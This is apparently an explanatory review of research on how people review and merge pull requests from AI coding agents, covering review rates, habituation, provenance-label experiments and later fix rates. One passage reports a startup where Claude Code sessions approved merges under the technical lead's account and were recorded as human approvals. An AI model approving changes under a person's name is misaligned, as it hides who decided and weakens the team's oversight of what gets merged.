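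Kernel review also relies on contributors to fix their mistakes after a merge. In his reply to Wu's email, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he doesn't trust contributors to get everything right, but trusts that "they will be around to fix it when they get it 'wrong'". An agent's session may end once the pull request is open, so its code can meet that standard only if the developer who submits it takes responsibility for fixing it later.

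## How do people review pull requests written by AI agents?

Most pull requests that coding agents opened in popular GitHub projects up to August 2025 have no recorded review. People who regularly reviewed agents' work approved more of it and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. By early 2026, projects were reviewing agents' changes about as often as people's, though the reviewer was often the developer who had given the agent its task.

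### How many get a recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset:

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| Both people and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

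People took part in reviewing 5,350 of the agents' pull requests, or 16%. In repositories where AIDev has pull requests by both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' (2,896 of 9,616) and 30.8% of the humans' (1,718 of 5,574). In the remaining repositories, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. The project seems to have mattered more than whether an agent wrote the change.

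Before comparing human and agent pull requests, Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests because bots or AI agents had written them. Studies that make this comparison with the uncleaned set count some bot and agent pull requests as human.

People took part about equally often in both kinds of pull request, but they wrote different things. In the shared repositories, 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on human ones. Apart from these instructions and commands to systems such as CI, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They can also exclude comments that report bugs. For example, a reviewer who spots the wrong total in the coupon change might write "@copilot fix the rounding", which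 the researchers' rules would count as an instruction.

### Reviews that leave no record

People may have read some of the 20,621 pull requests that have no recorded review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if someone had approved it without commenting. A developer who runs Codex or Cursor directly may also read, correct and test the code before opening the pull request, then merge it without writing anything. Colleagues may have discussed the change in a meeting or a chat.

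Maintainers merged 5,267 (65%) of the 8,106 bug-fix pull requests in the subset, closed 2,113 without merging them and left 726 open, according to *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026). The merge rate was 82% for Codex but only 42% for Copilot.

Many of the rest failed for reasons other than faults found in review. Alam and colleagues read 326 of the closed pull requests to find out why they failed. In 22% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem, and in 18% the change failed tests. Only 15% failed because the fix was wrong or incomplete.

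### Size and structure

Agents' pull requests may also attract fewer comments because they are smaller. Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests from AIDev with 5,081 merged human ones. They report the differences as Cliff's delta (δ), which is the probability that a randomly chosen human pull request has the higher value minus the probability that a randomly chosen agent one does. If ties count as half, the human one has the higher value in this share of pairs:

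share = (1 + δ) ÷ 2

The human pull request touches more files in about 72% of pairs (δ = 0.45), deletes more lines in 72%, and adds more lines in 64%.

These figures don't exactly match what a reviewer sees, because Ogenrwot and Businge added up the changed lines in every commit, the saved steps that make up a pull request. If an author writes a line in one commit and rewrites it in the next, both versions count, but the diff shows only the final one.

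They write that human pull requests often have more commits, but their totals average about 18 commits per agent pull request and 4.6 per human one. Both can be true if a few agent pull requests have very many commits.

A smaller diff takes less time to read, so a short review of an agent's change isn't necessarily hasty. The difference in deletions, however, could mean that agents sometimes add new code beside old code that a person would have replaced. Such leftover code is hard to see in a diff.

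### What reviewers comment on

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) found 19,450 inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, on 3,177 pull requests, or 9.5% of AIDev's curated subset. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* similarly reports that 90.6% of pull requests have no review comments. Codex wrote 65% of the subset and raises the overall figure considerably, because 98.2% of its pull requests have no review comments, compared with about 77% of the other agents' pull requests.

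An AI model sorted 19,007 of the comments into 12 themes. These were the most common:

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Core implementation and features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and simplifying code | 14.0% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or rejecting changes | 10.0% |

More than 5% of the comments were about tests, and 2.9% were about security. The model's labels matched a human's for 79% of the 571 comments in a test sample.

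The top row also covers suggestions about design and helper functions, which may not concern a defect, so it doesn't show that reviewers find more functional defects in agents' code than the 25% that Mäntylä and Lassenius found in human code. Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on pull requests in the same subset, and Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing comments written by bots, so the table may largely describe what AI reviewers comment on.

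Comments differed somewhat between accepted and rejected pull requests. Documentation was the main theme in 12.5% of accepted pull requests and 6.4% of rejected ones, perhaps because reviewers don't correct the wording of a change they plan to reject. Security was the main theme in 3.1% of accepted pull requests and 5.6% of rejected ones.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) did exclude comments by bots and by the pull request's own author. Its data run from December 2024 to September 2026, so they cover more recent agents than AIDev. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something already in the repository but outside the change. In one case, an agent was documenting a function, and the reviewer recommended highlighting a more commonly used version from a file the change didn't touch.

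The pattern was similar for human pull requests. Farrag thinks the true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. Like other counts of comments, this one doesn't measure how often reviewers open other files.

### Approval as reviewers gain experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues examined whether people change how they review agents' work as they see more of it. They studied the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, covering 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. They sorted each person's reviews from earliest to latest and divided them into deciles of experience.

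| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose unevenly, reaching 35.6% in the sixth decile and falling to 32.6% in the seventh. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

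The approval rate is the share of reviews, not pull requests, that are approvals. If a reviewer comments on a change in two reviews and approves it in a third, the rate is 33%. If the reviewer puts both comments in one review before approving, the rate is 50%, even though the requests and the outcome are the same. Some of the increase could come from shorter exchanges like this.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories to find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests 30.7% of the time and people's 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher than that.

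This makes general leniency unlikely, but it doesn't isolate the effect of experience with agents. It compares monthly averages, and too few people had enough reviews of both kinds to compare each person with themselves. The human pull requests also came from AIDev's set of 6,618, which includes the 1,044 that Duma and colleagues removed. Getting used to agents wouldn't by itself explain why approval of people's code fell, so something else was probably changing in these projects too.

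### Trust, workload or habit?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually sound, so approving more of it was reasonable. They may have had too much to review, or they may have got into the habit of approving and stopped looking closely.

Yu and colleagues think habit, probably made worse by workload, is a more likely reason for the rise in approvals than justified trust. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. Instead, reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed commented about as much as before.

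However, the number of comments depends on how much there is to criticise as well as on how carefully the reviewer looks. Approvals probably also carry fewer comments than other reviews, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers stayed just as careful. Suppose reviewers leave no inline comments when they approve and an average of 1.4 when they don't. Raising the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would then lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, nearly all of the observed fall.

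There is little evidence on workload. Reviewers falling behind would explain the longer waits, but Yu and colleagues found only a weak link between waiting time and approval, which could easily be due to chance. They don't know how many other changes each reviewer had to review.

Earned trust is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. Yu and colleagues found that later pull requests weren't shorter, so reviewers didn't simply have less to read. They also found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which seems to be evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects.

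Experience could also improve the code itself. A maintainer who assigns issues to Copilot may learn from the first twenty pull requests how to describe a task. The agent's later code would then be better, and the maintainer would be right to approve more of it. Copilot is the only agent whose approval clearly shifted, rising 9.1 points among 241 reviewers. The changes in approval for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance.

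The study's main gap is that it has no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and without such a measure the approval rate can't distinguish better code from worse reviewing:

approval rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of changes that are sound, a is how often the reviewer approves a sound change, and b is how often they approve a faulty one. With these invented figures, two very different developments produce almost the same rise:

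| | Sound changes (s) | Approval if sound (a) | Approval if faulty (b) | Overall approval | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 36% | 60% | 10% | 28% | 23% |
| Later, if the code improves | 65% | 60% | 10% | 42.5% | 8% |
| Later, if the reviewer stops looking closely | 36% | 60% | 32.5% | 42.4% | 49% |

In one case, a far smaller share of the changes the project approves are faulty, and in the other, about half are. Researchers could tell which is happening by planting similar defects in a reviewer's early and late reviews, or by tracing bugs in the approved code. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behaviour, but only weak evidence that they became careless.

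### Reviews since the summer of 2025

More recent data suggest that projects now merge a smaller share of agent code without review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests. The median time before a merge also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours.

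This result is compatible with what Yu and colleagues found, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the two as opposites. One is about how many changes get reviewed, and the other is about what experienced reviewers do in each review. A project that starts requiring approval for every change could have more reviews but less careful ones.

Who does the reviewing differs more. Agarwal and colleagues averaged these shares across projects for the whole period, including the early months:

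| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "author" means the developer who called the agent. If the agent is treated as the real author and that developer as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests got independent review, compared with 48% of people's pull requests. The agents' share drops to 25.4% if the agent is treated as a tool, because the developer is then checking their own work.

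Both ways of counting are valid, but they measure different things. The developer may see mistakes in the code more easily because they didn't write it. But they chose the task, so they are less likely than a colleague to notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

Half of the agents' pull requests got no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Other studies found more discussion of agents' work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that AI-written code went through 11.8% more review rounds. A few long discussions can raise the average even if most pull requests get no comments, and comments from bots can raise it further.

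In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied pull requests merged up to June 2026 in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally. The review rate was under 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter.

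Reviewers came to leave fewer comments per line of code, whether or not AI appeared to have helped write it. By June 2026, they left 64% fewer comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use. They left 54% fewer on changes with no sign of AI, though some of those probably involved AI too.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers may instead be writing as many comments as before but covering far more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. The same number of comments spread over that much more code would give 35% of the old rate of comments per line, which almost exactly matches the fall for AI-assisted changes. In that case, reviewers may be working as hard as before, even though each line gets less of their attention.

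### Approvals at one company

Findings from public repositories may not apply to companies, where colleagues know each other and rules often require an approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes one company, Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead. The London startup has three engineers and builds software for credit funds. It merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and at least 657 of them involved agents.

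From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a Claude Code session using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, so review coverage was complete by the measures in the studies above.

Manji himself had decided to accept some of these 71 changes and had left the other decisions to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. The public datasets could contain similar approvals, because researchers usually identify human reviewers by their accounts. Duma and colleagues may therefore have missed people who read a change without commenting, and counted some agents using a developer's account as people.

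## Does knowing that AI wrote the code change how carefully people review it?

Most reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code, and reviewers in one experiment looked longer at code with an AI label. So far there is little evidence that the label helps them find more defects in a pull request. Researchers have to measure stated caution, viewing time and defects found separately, because a reviewer can mean to be careful, or look at a line for a long time, and still miss the bug in it.

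The most direct test is to show two groups of reviewers identical code and change only the provenance label, which identifies the author as a person or an AI system. Any difference between the groups' reviews must then come from the label or from chance.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. In their ratings of initial trust that the code is correct, 64.9% trusted AI-authored pull requests less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more.

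The respondents also described different standards for approval. They chose what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, and what they typically do if one part is probably fine but they can't verify it in time:

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by their own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
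| In doubt, approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| In doubt, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| In doubt, ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| In doubt, block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Participants reported making about three kinds of check on average for both AI-written and human-written code. For AI-written code, more of them said they would run or inspect the tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for human code) or rewrite part of the logic to check it (20.5% against 11.1%). Fewer said they would ask for clarification, perhaps because the person who prompted the AI may not be able to explain the code.

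These answers describe what people believe they do. The question about human code always came first, on the same page as the one about AI code, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. Respondents may also have pictured different situations, such as a colleague's bug fix for one question and a stranger's large AI-generated feature for the other. The rise from 19.4% to 43.9% therefore doesn't measure how a label would affect reviews of the same code.

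### Which changes they would accept after CI passes

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* has the same four authors and the same numbers of respondents, countries and discarded responses. It almost certainly reports further questions from the same survey, so it can't count as independent confirmation. Respondents said how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if CI had passed.

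| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored | Gave the AI version a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
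| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |

Willingness fell most for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. CI can confirm that behaviour is unchanged only where tests cover it, so the reviewer has to check the rest independently or take the author's word for it. Half of the respondents would take a person's word, but only a fifth would do so for AI-generated code.

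The tiny difference for concurrency is misleading because few respondents would accept such a change from anyone without an explanation, so the figure had little room to fall. Yet 49% gave the AI version a lower rating, for example "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely".

The researchers describe the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. The human version of the question came first here too, and the version about AI code put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation.

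### Early experiments with labels

Huang and colleagues (2020) tested how people review code labelled as machine-written, before today's coding agents existed. According to Rahman and colleagues, 37 students reviewed pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine while Huang's team recorded their eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted slightly fewer pull requests with the machine label. The machine was described as an automatic bug-repair tool, which people had little experience with in 2020.

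Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students to check and repair code generated by GitHub Copilot, and told only some of them where it came from. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, report that the students who knew searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Rahman and colleagues report that knowing the source also improved some measures of performance.

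This is the best evidence that a label can improve results, but the students had to repair the code, so they had to keep looking until they found the fault. A reviewer can approve a change at any point. The study is also small, and students may react differently from people who review AI-written code every day.

### How long reviewers look

Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The files came from open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written all the code. In two of the files each person saw, the researchers marked one or two passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", an invented AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some reviewers saw a passage labelled and others saw the same passage unlabelled.

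An eye tracker recorded two things:

- Fixations are moments when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds. Their total length shows how long someone looked at a passage.
- Saccades are the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Reviewers spent longer looking at passages with the AI label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages and grew with complexity. For six lines with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

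The jumps between fixations stayed about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as unchanged thoroughness. Even so, many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They evidently spent more time on it but did not read it in finer detail.

The length of eye movements is only a rough measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who rereads a passage and works out what happens with an empty list is being more thorough, even if their eye movements are the usual length. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who look longer at faulty code tend to find more bugs, so the extra seconds might have helped. However, people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed its bug.

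Participants may have looked more at the labeled code for reasons other than believing that AI wrote it. The label highlighted the passage on screen, which would attract attention whatever the label said. It also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some repeatedly compared the prompt with the code, which takes time. Showing the same highlighted box with a human developer's name and a description of the task would have separated these effects from the effect of attributing the code to AI.

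Of the 32 participants, 20 said they applied the same criteria to all the code. One explained, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code". The other 12 changed what they looked for, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. A test manager who trusted AI's logic more than people's focused on code quality. Others expected logical errors and checked for those.

One game developer said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI would just seem strange. This suggests that labeling code as AI-generated could help reviewers question odd code they would otherwise accept.

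The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many the participants found, and had told them in advance that they wouldn't. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

### Whether they accept incorrect code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring detection. On GitHub, someone in a review can propose replacement code in response to a comment, and others can accept it with one click. Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a change that included one of these proposals. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the proposal was labeled as coming from a person or an AI, and took into account whether the proposal was correct.

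Participants could make a mistake by accepting an incorrect revision or rejecting a correct one. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The AI label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

The tasks were quite different, which may explain why this result and those of the two earlier experiments seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues' students judged whole pull requests, and Tang and colleagues' students had to produce working code. Accepting or rejecting a ready-made revision takes much less effort, and a one-click button may make it easy to accept a revision without much thought, regardless of who wrote it.

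The result on complexity may matter more for AI-written changes. Khojah and colleagues found that the extra time reviewers spent on code labelled as AI-written grew with the code's complexity. Singh and colleagues' participants made more mistakes on more complex code, and nobody has tested whether the extra time is enough to prevent them. Limiting the size of a change doesn't remove the problem, because a short change can also be complex.

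Acceptance isn't a perfect measure of detection either, because a reviewer may reject an incorrect revision for its style without noticing the fault. The revisions were also replies to a reviewer's comment, so participants already knew roughly what each one was supposed to do. Reviewers of a new pull request from an agent would first have to work that out.

### How they rate the code and its author

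*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run at Microsoft in October and November 2025, in which 447 engineers each reviewed four short changes. The page for each change showed an invented author's name, picture and job title, which was either the most junior engineering level or Principal Engineer, a senior one. The description ended by stating whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers randomly combined job titles, AI statements and changes.

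The engineers then rated the code and its author. Butler and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| Information shown | Effect on the author's competence rating |
|---|---|
| Author used AI | −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061) |
| Author is senior | +0.178 |

Disclosing the use of AI made no detectable difference to any of the ratings or to the number of comments. A senior title raised ratings of the author's competence and of the code, although the code was the same. The title didn't affect the number of comments.

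Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants said they use AI to generate code, so they had little reason to consider an author less competent for doing the same.

The experiment is less informative about coding agents because its label described a human author who had used AI as a tool and could presumably explain the code. Reviewers might react differently to a pull request that an agent opened under its own name.

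The study also doesn't show whether the engineers reviewed more carefully. Three of the four changes contained planted bugs, but the results cover ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't mean no effect

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. In a small experiment, chance can produce large differences, so a real effect may fail to reach significance.

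Suppose reviewers see an incorrect revision, and 50% accept it when the label names a human author, but only 42% accept it when the label names an AI. The conclusion depends on how many people took part:

| Reviewers per label | Observed effect of the AI label | 95% interval for the true effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points fewer accept it | 22 points fewer to 6 points more | No |
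| 1,000 | 8 points fewer accept it | 12 points fewer to 4 points fewer | Yes |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 100 reviewers per label, that range runs from the AI label preventing almost half of the wrong acceptances to causing a few more, so the experiment doesn't show that labels have no effect.

Singh and colleagues had 385 participants, but split them between two levels of complexity and two labels, and only those who saw an incorrect revision could wrongly accept it. Their result is evidence against a very large effect of the label, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

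Butler and colleagues' result is stronger because their interval is narrow, from −0.130 to +0.061. The penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on their scale, well outside that interval, so they can rule out an average penalty that large for the people and the label they tested.

However, a label can't affect someone who doesn't notice it, and Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had. Among reviews with written feedback, 12% of those with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the others, so some people did notice. If only 46% noticed, and the label had no effect on the rest, the lower end of the interval for those who noticed would be about −0.28 (−0.130 ÷ 0.46). In that case, the experiment couldn't rule out the earlier penalty among those people.

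An average effect close to zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. If a label makes half of the reviewers ten percentage points less likely to accept a faulty change and the other half ten points more likely, the average effect is zero even though the label affected everyone. Khojah and colleagues' interviews make this plausible, since some participants trusted AI's logic more than a person's and others trusted it less.

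### How caution and rising approval can both be true

In the AIDev data, people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work approved more of it over time. This seems to conflict with a survey in which most reviewers say they trust AI-authored pull requests less. In the same survey, more than twice as many reviewers say that, when in doubt, they would block an AI-authored pull request as say they would block a human-authored one.

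The survey question about blocking covers only cases where a reviewer has a doubt and no time to resolve it. Suppose this happens in one pull request out of ten. If reviewers did exactly what they said, blocking 43.9% of these instead of 19.4% would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the share of all pull requests they block (0.1 × 24.5). Approval could still rise for other reasons, such as better code or clearer tasks.

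How much a reviewer trusts a change before reading it also differs from what they decide afterwards. A reviewer may open an agent's pull request with low expectations, run the tests, find nothing wrong and approve it. If this happens often enough, their expectations should rise, and they may start to approve sooner. They could still trust agents less than they trust a colleague they have worked with for years.

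The survey and the experiments also make different comparisons. Respondents compared AI-authored pull requests in general with human ones. If the AI-authored ones in their projects contain more mistakes, it makes sense to demand more evidence for them. Most of the labelling experiments used the same code under both labels, so a reviewer who judges only the code should treat both versions alike. The same reviewer could do both without contradiction.

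Reviewers may also fail to do what they intend. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. A reviewer may plan to run every AI-written change but skip that step when fifteen are waiting. Participants in an experiment have only a few files to read and no queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that experienced teams with large diffs and a constant queue may respond to labels differently over time.

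Comparing what individual reviewers say with what they approve would help answer this question. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from projects in AIDev, but their survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the review records.

Even a reviewer who acts on their caution may not find more defects. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a warning that the change contained a vulnerability helped few of the developers who had missed the unchecked number. An AI label is a much vaguer warning, since it doesn't indicate whether the code has a fault. A reviewer who sees the label may spend another fifteen seconds on a function, but if the fault depends on a file outside the diff, they could spend all that time on code that looks correct.

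## How often do AI-written changes need fixing after they are merged?

In popular open-source projects in early 2025, 3.7% of merged pull requests written by AI agents needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of those written by people. Part of that gap may exist because the data is missing some fixes. At a company whose developers doubled their output with AI, reverts and follow-up fixes did not rise faster than output, but the measures were too coarse to detect a gap this small.

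### Ways to count escaped defects

In real projects, researchers look for escaped defects by counting things that such defects tend to cause:

| Measure | What researchers count | What it misses | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fixes | Changes that repair an earlier one | Faults nobody has noticed, and slow fixes | Unrelated repairs to the same file |
| Tracing | Changes that last touched the lines a fix alters | Faults whose fix only adds lines | Harmless edits to the same lines |
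| Reverts | Changes that developers undo | Faults that developers repair in place | Changes withdrawn for other reasons |
| Static-analysis warnings | Code patterns that a tool considers risky or untidy | Tidy code that does the wrong thing | Harmless patterns |
| Production incidents | Failures of the live system | Faults that cause no visible failure | Failures with other causes |

Suppose the coupon change stops the shop from issuing store credit. A customer complains six weeks later, and a developer fixes the fault in another file. A study that counts fixes to the same file within 30 days would miss this fault. Studies that count reverts, static-analysis warnings or outages would also miss it, because it led to none of them.

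*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a production failure caused by an AI system that changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving code from one file to another. The change turned a statement that logged an error into an endless loop, which crashed the system. A standard diff usually shows moved code as lines removed from one file and added to another, so the two words would not have appeared side by side. Schneier doesn't describe the team's review, so it is unclear whether the diff display was to blame.

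### Checking whether a later change is really a fix

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later fixes to 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones. All came from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

- It was merged into the same project within 30 days.
- AIDev labelled it as a bug fix.
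- It changed at least one file that the original had changed.
- At least one shared file was not a changelog, a generated file or another file that changes in nearly every pull request.

Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of later data, 22.9% had a candidate fix. Many candidates were not actual fixes, because two changes to a busy file may be unrelated. Two of the researchers therefore read the descriptions, commit messages and shared-file diffs for 50 pairs and judged whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs and used these to develop an AI judge, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which assessed the other 4,716 pairs.

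Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a verified fix, a fifth of the share that had a candidate fix. A researcher checked 60 pairs that the AI judge had labeled as fixes and found that 54 were correct, with the same accuracy for agent and human pull requests. Correcting for those errors lowers the rate to about 4.1%.

### Comparing agents with people

The 4.5% has no direct human counterpart, because AIDev's human pull requests stop a month before the agents' do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the earlier end date to both groups:

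| Author | Merged pull requests | With a verified fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| People | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

Some projects fix bugs faster than others, so the study also compared agents with people within each of the 218 projects that had both, then combined the results. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's pull request as for a person's, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes are rare, the ratio of probabilities is almost the same, at 1.59. The absolute difference in the table is about 1.3 pull requests per hundred.

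The comparison adjusts for the project but not for the kind of work, so the agents' changes may have needed more fixes because the agents got more error-prone tasks. The earlier end date also left only four Cursor pull requests and no verified fixes for Copilot, so the result probably reflects Devin and the first two weeks of Codex.

### Fixes that the data may lack

A more serious problem is that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues drew the candidate fixes only from the same two sets of pull requests. AIDev has only about 6,600 human pull requests, which must be a small fraction of those in its projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* counts more than 200,000 closed pull requests not attributed to agents in just 489 Python projects, over a year or less. The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore probably misses many fixes made by people.

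This could distort the comparison, because people wrote 89% of the verified fixes to human pull requests but only 27% of those to agents' pull requests. Suppose the data contain half of the fixes that people wrote, and each missing fix belongs to a pull request that had none:

| Original author | Observed rate | Rate with the missing fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3.68% | 4.7% (3.68 × 1.274) |
| People | 2.34% | 4.4% (2.34 × 1.891) |

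The gap would nearly disappear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because they used the same criteria for both groups, but those criteria can still miss more fixes in one group than in the other. The comparison could also understate the gap if some of the "human" pull requests came from unmarked agents, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Who writes the fixes

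The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, though counting the missing human fixes would lower that share. The agents may not have noticed their own mistakes, since a user could have reported the bug and a maintainer could have assigned it to the same agent.

Studies that count only fixes by people will miss many faults in agents' code. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) studied commits that agents made directly, which are largely absent from AIDev. For files where a person had fixed a bug, they checked who had made the previous change. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. They take this as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects.

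The ratio could be that low even if agents and people introduced defects at the same rate. If people fix 27% of the defects in agents' code and 89% of those in human code, and agents write a small share of the commits, the expected ratio is about 0.31 (0.274 ÷ 0.891). If AIDev is missing half of the human fixes, the expected ratio is closer to 0.46. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from agents fixing their own code.

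Khosravani and Mockus also compared how often developers reverted commits by agents and by people in the same projects:

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

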